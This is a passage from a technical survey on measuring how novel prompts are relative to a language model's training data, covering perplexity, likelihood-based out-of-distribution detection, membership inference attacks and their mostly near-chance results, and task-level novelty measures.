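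The later documents may still have had much in common with the earlier ones. One collection consists of Wikipedia articles about events, which nearly always contain dates, so a classifier may need little more than the year to tell later articles from earlier ones. An article about a 2024 election could differ from hundreds of older election reports only in its names and numbers. Replacing dates and names with placeholders before running the test would show how much of the difference remains.

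Prompts can also ask about new events in familiar words. "Who won last night?" may be about a match played long after the training cutoff, but people have typed the same words for years, so neither a classifier nor MAUVE would detect anything unusual about it.

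## Perplexity and token loss as signs of unfamiliar text

The methods described so far compare an input with other text. A shortcut is to use the model's own probabilities, because training raises the probability of text that resembles the training data. If the model gives a prompt low probabilities, the prompt may be unlike most of its training text. This works for some kinds of text, but repetition, length, language and formatting also change the probabilities, often by more than novelty does.

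### Computing token loss and perplexity

The loss of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, based on the tokens before it:

loss(xᵢ) = −ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

In these terms, the perplexity of a text with N tokens is:

perplexity = exp[(1/N) Σ loss(xᵢ)]

Suppose a model reads "Dorota kept my whole deposit", each word is one token, and the probabilities are these invented ones:

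| Token | Dorota | kept | my | whole | deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 9.21 | 4.61 | 2.30 | 3.91 | 0.69 |

The mean loss is 4.14 and the perplexity is about 63. If the sentence began with "She", with a probability of 0.01, and the other probabilities stayed the same, the perplexity would be 25. A single name can therefore more than double the perplexity of a short, otherwise ordinary sentence.

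The main advantage of perplexity and token loss is that measuring them doesn't require access to the training corpus. They take one pass through the model, with no need for an index of many terabytes, and the model's probabilities reflect all of the training data, including the parts the developer keeps secret. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity for this reason, after checking that it correlates with n-gram counts in an open corpus. Seegmiller and Preum also included perplexity among their measures of shift between sets of prompts.

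The method requires the model's probabilities for the input. Outsiders can compute these if the developer has published the weights, but usually can't for a closed model. They can use an open model instead, but then the score measures how predictable the text is to the open model.

A text can also have low perplexity without having a precedent. The shopping list whose items change places consists of common words in grammatical sentences, so its average loss is probably ordinary even though the task is very strange.

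### Foreign images that looked familiar

The best-known failure of likelihood as a sign of unfamiliar input comes from work on image models around 2019. Likelihood is the probability or probability density that a model gives an input. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses a model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The model gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, than to its own training images. Yet none of the images that researchers generated with it looked like house numbers.

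One explanation is that simple inputs are easy to predict, whether or not they are familiar. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, found that squares of a single colour got the highest likelihoods and random noise the lowest. When they simplified the noise by averaging it over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood rose at each step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and the size of the compressed image file was stronger than −0.9. A file compressor with no training on images would have detected unfamiliar data about as well as the model did.

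Serrà and colleagues therefore subtract the compressed size L(x) from the model's loss, with both in bits and divided by the size of the image:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A higher score means a more foreign input. With Glow, using this score raised the AUC from 0.083 to 0.950 for telling images of house numbers apart from CIFAR-10 images. (An AUC below 0.5 means that the foreign inputs were mostly rated as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images.) The AUC rose much less for CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to those in CIFAR-10, from 0.582 to 0.736.

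Serrà and colleagues tested only images, but the same subtraction is possible for text. If a language model encodes ordinary prose at 1 bit per character and a compressor at 3, the prose scores 1 − 3 = −2. A line repeated a hundred times might take 0.1 and 0.2 bits per character, and so score −0.1. A random hexadecimal key takes about 4 with either, and so scores near 0. The repeated line no longer looks more familiar than the prose, but the key still looks the least familiar of the three. Compressors also work badly on short texts, and most chat prompts are short.

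Another explanation, from Nalisnick and colleagues, is that the most probable inputs are not typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because vastly more sequences contain around ten tails. Its mean loss is 0.11 per flip, compared with an average of 0.33 for this coin, so a sequence can be suspicious because its loss is too low.

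Their test flags a batch of inputs if its mean loss is too far from that of the training data in either direction:

|mean loss of the batch − mean loss of the training data| > ε

The test sets ε by measuring how far the mean loss varies by chance across many held-out batches of the same size. It worked in several of the difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. It also can't detect foreign data whose losses match those of the training data. This is a serious limitation for a general language model, whose training text ranges from software licences to poems. Almost any single prompt has a loss within the range of losses on that text, so the test is better suited to batches of prompts or to a model with a narrow purpose.

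### Tests on language models

Likelihood can fail just as badly on text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested it with Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 to 13 billion parameters in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. With internet newsgroup posts as the familiar text and sentences from film reviews as the foreign text, raw likelihood had an AUC of about 0.008. When a film review sentence was paired with a newsgroup post, the sentence got the higher likelihood about 99% of the time.

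Much of this is an effect of length. The likelihood of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so at a mean loss of 2, a sentence of 20 tokens has a total loss of 40 and a post of 300 tokens has one of 600. Perplexity uses the total loss divided by the number of tokens, which removes this error.

Ren and colleagues, whose distance measure appears in the section on embeddings, also tested perplexity on their two models, one that summarises BBC articles and one that translates English into French. The perplexities for familiar and foreign inputs overlapped heavily, and articles from CNN and the Daily Mail had lower perplexities than the BBC articles. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues later repeated much of the comparison in *AP-OOD* (2026). The table gives AUCs for detecting foreign text.

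| Foreign text | Model | Perplexity (Ren) | Perplexity (Hofmann) | Relative distance (Ren) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | Summariser | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | Summariser | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Reddit stories | Summariser | 0.91 | 0.83 | Over 0.99 |
| IT text | Translator | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Film subtitles | Translator | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
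| Legal text | Translator | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The relative distance in the last column compares the embedding of the model's output with the embeddings of outputs for its training domain and for general web text. It was far better than perplexity on everything except legal text. But fitting it took 10,000 training examples for the summariser and 100,000 for the translator, so it lacks perplexity's main advantage, which is that it needs no fitting.

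Both studies measured the perplexity of the model's own summary or translation given the input, not the perplexity of the input. When the summariser received a CNN article, it often produced only "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that may well have had a low loss. The results are therefore good evidence against using a model's confidence in its output to detect unfamiliar inputs, but weaker evidence against using the perplexity of the input itself.

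For IT text and subtitles, the two studies got opposite results with the same kind of translation model and the same datasets. Ren and colleagues trained their model for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000, which may partly explain the difference. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that an article has more good summaries than a sentence has good translations. High perplexity in a summary may therefore mean only that the model had many acceptable options.

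Hofmann and colleagues tested the perplexity of inputs with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile. The AUC was 0.99 for tweets, 0.90 for articles about long Covid, 0.86 for hospital notes, 0.65 for posts from the forum 4chan and 0.48 for companies' annual reports. The mean was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.65 for nearest neighbours, so perplexity can beat simple embedding scores on inputs to a general language model. It probably failed on annual reports because they contain a lot of standard wording.

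Larger models also give high probabilities to text that should be unusual. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested 35 base models (models without post-training) and found that their probabilities did not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. In one test, *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) found that probabilities also did not reliably identify sentences whose last two words had been reversed. A word that fits the topic can get a fairly high probability even if the sentence makes no sense.

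### Comparing two models

A better approach is to ask how much more probable a text is to one model than to another. Zhang and colleagues finetune a model on the familiar kind of text and divide the probability from the original base model by the probability from the finetuned one:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_finetuned(x)

The logarithm of this ratio is the finetuned model's total loss minus the base model's. Simple or short texts have low total loss under both models, so the subtraction cancels much of the effect of simplicity and length.

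For example, suppose a company finetunes a model on legal documents. A contract clause has a mean loss per token of 3.0 with the base model and 2.4 with the finetuned one, while a recipe has losses of 1.9 and 2.1. The ratio correctly marks the recipe as foreign, because finetuning lowered the loss on the clause by 0.6 and raised it on the recipe by 0.2. The finetuned model's loss alone would make the recipe look more familiar than the clause.

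These are the AUCs for Llama 2 7B:

| Familiar text | Foreign text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) | Requests of other types | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests of 150 types (CLINC150) | Requests of other types | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
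| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The ratio did worse on text messages, probably because spammers deliberately misspell words to get past filters. The method uses the base model as a stand-in for all foreign text, but the base model also gives these misspellings low probabilities. Email headers cause a similar problem.

Short questions are a bigger problem when studying chat prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ratio from a model finetuned on maths could distinguish competition problems from reading-comprehension questions. Computing the ratio on the question alone gave an AUC of 0.21. Generating an answer and computing the ratio on that instead raised the AUC to 0.64. With a legal model, the same change raised it from 0.25 to 0.91. The answer provides more text to measure, but the score then depends partly on what the model wrote.

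A similar correction helps in detecting AI-written text. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that absolute perplexity wrongly singles out informal human writing. Correcting for how probable human text is in general reduced the AUC for this error from 0.78 to 0.51, close to chance.

The ratio measures distance from the finetuning data, not from the pretraining corpus. Measuring novelty relative to pretraining would require a second model trained on different text, and the result would depend on which model was used. *WildTrace* (2026) notes that some tests for whether a particular text was in the training data also calibrate one model's score with another's.

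### Looking at individual tokens

Averages can hide a small amount of unusual text. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 995 have a loss of 2 and five in a row have a loss of 12. The perplexity of the whole prompt is 7.8, compared with 7.4 if every token had a loss of 2. In a window of 20 tokens that includes all five, the perplexity is 90. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in its own benchmark for testing safety monitors, where perplexity worked well only if many of the tokens in a conversation were unusual.

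A researcher can therefore report the whole profile of losses, or at least the highest mean loss in any window. But longer texts contain more windows and so more chances of a high value, so researchers should compare texts of similar length. *A Perplexity and Menger Curvature-Based Approach for Similarity Evaluation* (2025) notes that there is little research on how perplexity varies within a sentence.

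The best evidence for keeping token-level detail comes from embeddings. Suppose familiar texts consist of two tokens with the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfamiliar texts consist of two tokens with the vectors (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The mean is (0, 0) in both cases, so every score based on the mean is the same for both. Hofmann and colleagues' method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to weight more heavily instead of averaging them equally. In the test with Pythia-160M, it had a mean AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for perplexity and 0.68 for Mahalanobis distance on averaged vectors.

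Another correction compares each token's loss with the average loss expected under the model's own probabilities at that point. If a model gives each of 16 possible characters a probability of 1/16, the loss is 2.77 whichever one comes next, so a loss of 2.77 isn't unusual there. If it gives one token a probability of 0.99 and a different one appears, the loss is far above the average. One method in *WildTrace* adjusts each token's log-probability this way and also divides by the standard deviation.

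### What distorts the scores in deployment

Repetition lowers perplexity because language models can copy from earlier in their input. For example, an agent might have a mean loss of 3 when it first reads a private 500-token file and 0.1 when it rereads the file after a small edit. Perplexity falls from 20 for the first copy to 4.7 for both together, although the file is just as new relative to the training text. Counting only the first copy of each passage avoids this drop.

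Even without repetition, later tokens tend to be easier to predict because the model has more context. The first word of the sentence about Dorota had a loss of 9.21 partly because nothing came before it. A two-word prompt can therefore have a much higher perplexity than a long document on a rarer subject. A system prompt that describes the assistant as helping tenants with disputes also makes words such as "deposit" more probable. Researchers should therefore compare tokens at similar positions and decide whether to include the system prompt.

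Random strings have the opposite effect. A key of 64 random hexadecimal characters contains 256 bits of information, or about 177 nats, so no model can average a total loss below that on such keys unless it has memorised them. Suppose a prompt has 200 ordinary tokens with a mean loss of 2 nats, and a programmer adds a 40-token key. The total loss rises from 400 to about 577, and the perplexity from 7.4 to 11. The exact key is new, but public code contains many strings of the same kind. Replacing keys, file hashes and similar strings with a placeholder before computing the score would remove most of this effect.

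Perplexity is hard to compare between languages because tokenizers split words differently. A word that is one token with a probability of 1/1,000 has a perplexity of 1,000, but if the tokenizer splits the same word into three tokens whose probabilities multiply to 1/1,000, the perplexity is 10. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes removes this effect, though languages also differ in how much they express per character. Ordinary content can still look unfamiliar when it is written in a less common language. When Feng and colleagues added perplexity to a safety monitor trained on English conversations, the monitor went from flagging no harmless Swahili conversations to flagging 10.9% of them.

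Perplexity can make text written by language models look more familiar than it is. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that older models such as GPT-2 give this text lower perplexity than human writing, so consistently that detectors use low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship. The same effect lowers the perplexity of an agent's own earlier output and of text pasted from another chatbot. A newly generated report may therefore have lower perplexity than a human-written page that was in the training data.

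Post-training changes the probabilities again, so a base model and its chat version can give different scores to the same text. The base model is the natural choice for measuring novelty relative to the pretraining corpus, but its scores can miss requests that are unusual relative to post-training. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven instruction-tuned models gave answers that were 14% to 48% less comprehensive under simple restrictions, such as using no commas, while base models showed no consistent decline.

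The researchers then had three of the models answer freely and rewrite their answers without commas or without the word "the". The corresponding base models' perplexity on the rewritten answers was 1.15 times that on the unrestricted answers for Llama, 1.51 times for Mistral and 2.54 times for Qwen. For Llama and Mistral at least, the base models' perplexity on text without commas was close to normal, even though asking for such text disrupted the chat versions.

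Perplexity can also change during training for reasons unrelated to how familiar the text is. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), the model checkpoint with the highest accuracy on foreign data had one of the worst perplexities on that data. As training continued, the model became more confident, so each remaining mistake raised its perplexity more. A rise in perplexity from one version of a model to the next therefore doesn't by itself show that users' prompts have become less familiar.

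## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference methods use scores like perplexity to try to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data, which is a narrower question than how new the text is. Researchers use them to check for leaks of private records, and to look for copyrighted books and test questions in training sets that companies keep secret. In fair tests on pretrained language models, most of these methods do little better than guessing. This limits their use as a check on novelty, though they would be convenient because they need no access to the corpus.

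### Measuring success

A membership inference method, usually called an attack, gives each text a score and classifies it as seen or unseen by whether the score passes a threshold. To test an attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. They usually report the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random seen text as more likely to be seen than a random unseen one. Suppose the score is the mean loss per token, three seen texts have losses of 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1, and three unseen texts have losses of 2.2, 2.9 and 3.3. The seen text has the lower loss in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

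An attack with a mediocre AUC might still identify a few texts with near certainty, so researchers also report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags 1% of the unseen texts, then measure the share of seen texts it flags. Random guessing would also flag 1% of the seen texts.

### From raw loss to the likelihood-ratio attack

Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it uses, so the simplest attack classifies texts with a low loss as seen. But a text can also have a low loss because it is simple or repetitive. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tests this attack and four others designed to correct for this problem. In the formulas, L(x) is the mean loss of text x, and a lower score counts as evidence that the text was seen.

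| Attack | Score | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | L(x) | Training lowers the loss |
| Compression | L(x) / compressed size of x | Simple texts also compress well |
| Reference model | L(x) − loss under a second model | A hard text is hard for both models |
| Neighbourhood | L(x) − mean loss of slightly altered copies | Training favours the exact wording |
| Min-K% | Mean loss of the K% least probable tokens | Unseen texts contain more very surprising tokens |

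For the earlier example, "Dorota kept my whole deposit", Min-K% with K set to 40 averages the two highest of the five token losses, 9.21 and 4.61, which gives 6.91. In practice, K is usually 10 or 20 and the texts are much longer.

A good reference model would have trained on the same kind of text as the model being tested, but not on the same documents. This is hard to arrange because most developers collect their data from the same web. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models and found that most worked badly.

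The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, solves this problem at great expense. The researcher trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of them train on any given text x. The losses of these models on x form two groups, and the researcher fits a bell curve to each. The score is

p_in(loss of the target model on x) / p_out(loss of the target model on x)

where p_in is the curve for models that trained on x and p_out the curve for models that did not. Suppose the first group has a mean loss of 2.90, the second has a mean of 3.00, and both have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target model's loss is 2.92, the ratio is about 3.3, which is moderate evidence that the model trained on x. The other attacks have to separate the effect of training from the differences between one text and another. LiRA compares the same text across models, so those differences drop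 out.

### Results on seen and unseen texts from the same source

Duan and colleagues published the first broad test of these attacks on pretrained language models. They used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and took seen texts from the Pile's training set and unseen texts from its test set. Across seven sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and general web pages, no attack had an AUC above 0.6 except on code from GitHub, where the highest was 0.72. On a sample of the whole Pile, the reference-model attack scored 0.558 against the largest model, and the other four attacks scored between 0.511 and 0.521.

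These attacks use little compute, so a stronger one might have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by scaling up LiRA. They trained more than 4,000 models on parts of the web corpus C4 and used 128 reference models for each attack. The models discussed below trained on their data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

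| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

All of these results are above chance, so pretraining leaves a trace of individual texts. But the trace is hard to detect, even for an attacker who can train 128 more models, and the result varies erratically with model size. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to have been seen by the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were in its training data, compared with about 500 for a random choice. The model was also very unlikely to recite these texts. Given the first 50 tokens of the one easiest to recite, it would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing the next 50.

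Current models probably retain even less of a typical document, because they train on more text for their size. Olmo 3 32B trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. When Hayes and colleagues varied the amount of training data for their 140-million-parameter model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million documents and fell below 0.7 with 10 million.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest test of the attacks that need less compute. Developers shuffle the training data before they start, so the texts used just before and just after a given point in training differ only by chance. Wang and colleagues took a copy of each Pythia model saved after 97,000 training steps. They drew seen texts from before that point and unseen texts from the next 1,500 steps. Before testing the attacks, they confirmed that classifiers with access only to the texts could not tell the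 two groups apart.

Six membership inference attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. With a standard error of about 0.013, none was significantly above chance (0.5). For OLMo 7B, the range was 0.490 to 0.521. At a 1% false-positive rate, the highest true-positive rate was 2.5%, on the smallest Pythia model, from an attack that compares a model with slightly altered copies of itself. The same attack's rate fell to 0.6% on the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

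These results don't rule out a small effect. Each test used 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts, which is too few to reliably distinguish an AUC of 0.52 from chance. Wang and colleagues also lacked the compute to run LiRA, so their findings are compatible with those of Hayes and colleagues.

### Why earlier tests looked successful

Several papers had reported much higher accuracy. When the training data was secret, researchers had to guess which texts the model had seen, often from dates. WikiMIA, a popular test set, treats Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as seen and pages about events from 2023 onwards as unseen. An attack can then do well by detecting the age of a text. The word-frequency classifiers described in the section on distribution shift separate such collections for the same reason.

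Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight test sets of this kind in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. For each set, they built a "blind" classifier with no access to the model, and it did at least slightly better than the best published attack. The table shows four of the test sets.

| Test set | How the unseen texts differ | Measure | Best attack | Blind classifier |
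|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | At least six years newer | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books from 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers | From the month after the data ends | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Collected separately | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the classifiers were very simple. The one for arXiv classified a paper as seen if all the years in its citations were before 2022. For WikiMIA, just checking whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of the seen texts at a 5% false positive rate, which already beat the best attack.

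Narrowing the gap in dates between seen and unseen texts helps but doesn't remove the problem. In another arXiv test, the seen papers were from February 2023 and the unseen ones from March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a label from the submission template for a computer vision conference.

The comparison is a little unfair to the attacks, because most of the blind classifiers were trained on labelled examples of seen and unseen texts, which a real attacker would rarely have. The date rules needed no such training. Das and colleagues' results don't rule out that an attack detects real signs of training as well as the date, but a high score on these test sets is no evidence that it does.

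Removing duplicates can create a subtler difference between the training and test sets, even when all the texts come from one corpus. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rare document with two copies. Deduplication removes one copy if both are in the training set but keeps both if they are in the test set, because researchers compare the test set only with the training set. The test set used by Duan and colleagues has this problem, and on some versions of it a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.86.

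### The n-gram coverage attack

Most membership inference attacks need the model's token probabilities, so they rarely work on closed models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the model's output. The model is given the first half of a text and writes 50 or 100 continuations, and each one is compared with the real second half. A continuation's coverage is the share of words in the real second half that fall inside a run of words, of at least a set length, that also appears in the continuation. A model that trained on the text should sometimes reproduce parts of it, so the highest coverage among the continuations is a natural choice for the final score.

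| Seen and unseen texts | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Famous books, and books from after 2023 | GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.91 |
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and from after March 2024 | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Training and test texts from the Pile | Pythia 12B | 0.54 |
| Dolma texts, and held-out texts from an earlier version of Dolma | OLMo 7B | 0.54 |

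The first two results have the same weakness as the tests that Das and colleagues criticised. A model can continue an article about a 2014 election better than one about an event after its training ended, even if it didn't train on that article. Hallinan and colleagues designed the third test to reduce this problem, and GPT-4's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.57. Part of the fall may instead be because a new version of an article often keeps passages from the old one, which the model could reproduce in both cases.

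On the Pile, the attack did about as well as raw loss even though it uses only a model's output, but both were close to chance. The Dolma result is harder to interpret because Min-K% had an AUC of 0.45 for OLMo 1B on the same texts, more than three standard errors below 0.5. Training on a text shouldn't make a model assign it lower probabilities, so the texts in the training data probably differ from the others in some other way.

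### A newer detector

A low loss is stronger evidence of training if the model was unsure what would come next. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, therefore subtract half of each token's expected loss, a correction like the one in the previous section:

score = mean of [loss − 0.5 × expected loss]

The method averages this score over only the first occurrence of each token, which reduces the effect of repetition. Suppose two tokens both have a loss of 1, but the expected loss was 1 for the first and 3 for the second. Their scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and the second token's lower score is better evidence that the model trained on the text.

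The method had the best average result on all three of their test sets. Two of the sets separate seen from unseen texts by date. On the third, the collection from Duan and colleagues, the method's AUC averaged 0.600 across seven sources and five Pythia models. Its AUCs were 0.80 to 0.87 on GitHub, which raised the average, but only 0.52 to 0.55 on general web pages. AECA, an earlier detector from some of the same researchers, reached 0.51 to 0.53 on the web pages.

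The correction does seem to extract a little more information from the same probabilities. But the GitHub figures may partly reflect how the test set was deduplicated, and Ke and colleagues didn't run their method on the cleaner split from *CheckMIABench*. On ordinary web text, the newest methods still perform much closer to chance than to reliable detection.

### Few passes over a lot of text

The best-supported explanation for these results is that a model usually trains on each document only once or a few times, among billions of others. More passes over the same data make the attacks work much better. Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model on the same data ten times, and LiRA's AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. They also compared training a 44-million-parameter model once on a full dataset with training it twice on half of that dataset.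 The total amount of training was the same, but the AUC was 0.620 with one pass and 0.744 with two.

Ke and colleagues ran a more extreme version with GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They randomly divided 111 recent Wikipedia texts into two groups and trained the model further on only one group. The gap in mean loss between the groups was 0.04 at first, 0.94 after eight passes and 2.63 after sixteen. A gap of 0.94 means the unseen texts typically had about 2.6 times the perplexity of the others. After about nine passes, the new score separated the two groups completely. Because the division was random, differences in date or source can't explain the result.

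Hayes and colleagues found that texts seen late in training were easier to detect than those seen earlier, and that longer texts were easier to detect than shorter ones. Detection may therefore work better on post-training data, which a model trains on last. For the TÜLU models, Hallinan and colleagues found that raw loss separated instruction-tuning data from other instructions with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.92. But the unseen instructions came from datasets that the developers had decided not to use, so differences between the datasets could explain much of the separation.

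### Unseen texts that are partly seen

The distinction between seen and unseen text is also unclear, because new documents repeat phrases, quotations and standard wording from old ones. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the 7-grams in the Pile's test documents also occur in its training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 41.0% for biomedical papers and 76.9% for GitHub. A GitHub file can therefore count as unseen even though the model trained on most of its 7-grams.

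Complete copies of held-out texts in the training set have little effect on an attack's AUC. Merrill and colleagues found 2.4% of held-out Pile documents whole in the training set. With that many copies, an attack that identified every text the model had trained on would still have an AUC of about 0.988, instead of 1. Partial overlap could have a larger effect, but that effect is hard to measure. Duan and colleagues found that attacks worked better when the unseen texts had little overlap with the training data. Those texts are also less like the training data in general, which might be enough to give them a higher loss. The attacks may therefore have worked better because loss responds to familiar wording, rather than because they detect exact membership.

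Small edits can instead make a familiar text look new. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in seen texts, the attacks classified the results as unseen with high confidence, often higher than for texts that really were unseen. This is probably because a few odd substitutions raise the loss sharply. By the strict definition these classifications were correct, since the edited texts were not in the training data. But they are misleading as a measure of novelty, because a copied page with a few changed words is almost entirely familiar.

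### What this means for novelty

An AUC close to 0.5 means the scores of seen and unseen texts overlap almost completely. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.513 corresponds to a gap of about 0.05 standard deviations between their means. Ordinary differences between texts affect the scores far more than whether the model was trained on them.

A model can learn something from each training text even if its loss is nearly useless for judging whether a single prompt was in the training data. Suppose training on a text lowers its mean loss by 0.02, while losses vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.4. The AUC for single texts would be about 0.51. With 10,000 seen and 10,000 unseen texts, however, the difference between the two averages would be about 3.5 standard errors, which is easy to detect.

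Membership inference is a poor way to pick out the few prompts that were in the training data. The best true-positive rate in *CheckMIABench* is 2.5% at a 1% false-positive rate. If one prompt in 100 was in the training data, an attack with those rates run on 100,000 prompts would correctly flag 25 of the 1,000 that were in the data and wrongly flag 990 others. If the corpus is available, searching it directly would be far more reliable.

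Whether an exact text was in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how familiar it is to a model. Suppose a web crawl included one tenant's post about a burnt worktop but missed a similar post on the same forum. After ordinary pretraining, the model would probably predict both about equally well. A strange puzzle that appeared once, early in training, may be hardly more familiar than one that never appeared. The main exceptions are texts that appear many times, such as the Apache licence, which a model may be able to reproduce almost word for word.

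All of this applies to unseen texts from the same source as the training data. In the clean tests, the texts seen in training were chosen at random, but live prompts may not resemble a random sample of the training corpus. They may be newer, in another language, or mostly tool output, and the model may then behave quite differently.

Although the flawed tests are poor measures of membership, they show that a model's loss can differ between older and newer text. For the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, raw loss distinguished between Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and articles from after March 2024 with an AUC of 0.74. Das and colleagues also report that attacks on Pythia improved as the unseen arXiv papers got newer.

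A researcher could use the same approach to compare live prompts with held-out training documents. An AUC well above 0.5 would mean that the prompts are less predictable to the model, but the researcher could attribute the difference to novelty only if the two groups were similar in length and format.

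## Measuring whether the task itself is new

The measures described so far start from the text of an input, so they can miss a change in what the input asks for. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, and separately to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31. GPT-4 got only the first right. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it is common on the web, while the second has no common use. Yet the two requests differ by only two digits, and an embedding would probably place them very close together.

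Conversely, a prompt can have new wording without posing a new task, as with the one about Dorota's scorch mark. New wording doesn't imply new ideas either. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) made a language model favour less probable words, which roughly doubled the 4-gram novelty of its text relative to OLMo 2's training data without detectably changing the ideas.

### Sorting prompts into tasks

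The most direct method is to write a list of tasks, have a language model label every prompt with one of them, and label a reference corpus the same way. The coverage is then:

prompts whose task occurs at least m times in the corpus / all prompts

This measure ignores wording and subject, as a measure of task novelty should. But as with any description of a task, the result depends on how detailed the list of categories is. With the few dozen categories that companies use in their usage reports, coverage would be close to 100%.

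Web pages are also hard to label by task. For example, a page may contain a translated recipe with no sign that it is a translation. Instruction data is easier to label because each example contains a request and a response, but a search of instruction data alone would miss tasks that a model learned from the web.

### Counting task-grams

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, avoid a list of labels by looking for phrases that connect a task's inputs to its outputs. For translation from Spanish to English, the method works like this:

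1. Collect Spanish sentences with their English translations.
2. List the n-grams on each side and embed them. Keep the pairs whose cosine similarity is above a threshold, such as "buenos días" and "good morning". These pairs are the task-grams.
3. Count the documents in the corpus that contain both halves of a pair, however far apart.
4. Divide by the number of times the input half occurs.

The result estimates how likely the output phrase is, given the input phrase:

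P(output phrase | input phrase) = C(both phrases) / C(input phrase)

If "buenos días" occurred 10,000 times and 400 documents contained both it and the phrase paired with it, the ratio of the second number to the first would be 0.04. Adding up the counts for all the pairs in a test item gives a rough measure of how much relevant text the corpus contains.

Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia models and the Pile, after checking that the Pile shared no long n-grams with their test sets. In models with more than 410 million parameters, performance on translation, trivia questions, MMLU exam questions and GSM8K maths problems generally improved as the count rose.

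Wang and colleagues then used a rank correlation to test whether the models' probabilities followed the corpus frequencies. The correlation was above 0.35 for trivia questions with pairs of 3-grams, but it was not significant for translation or GSM8K. They conclude that trivia depends more on memorisation, while translation and maths depend more on generalisation. The evidence for maths is weak because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems.

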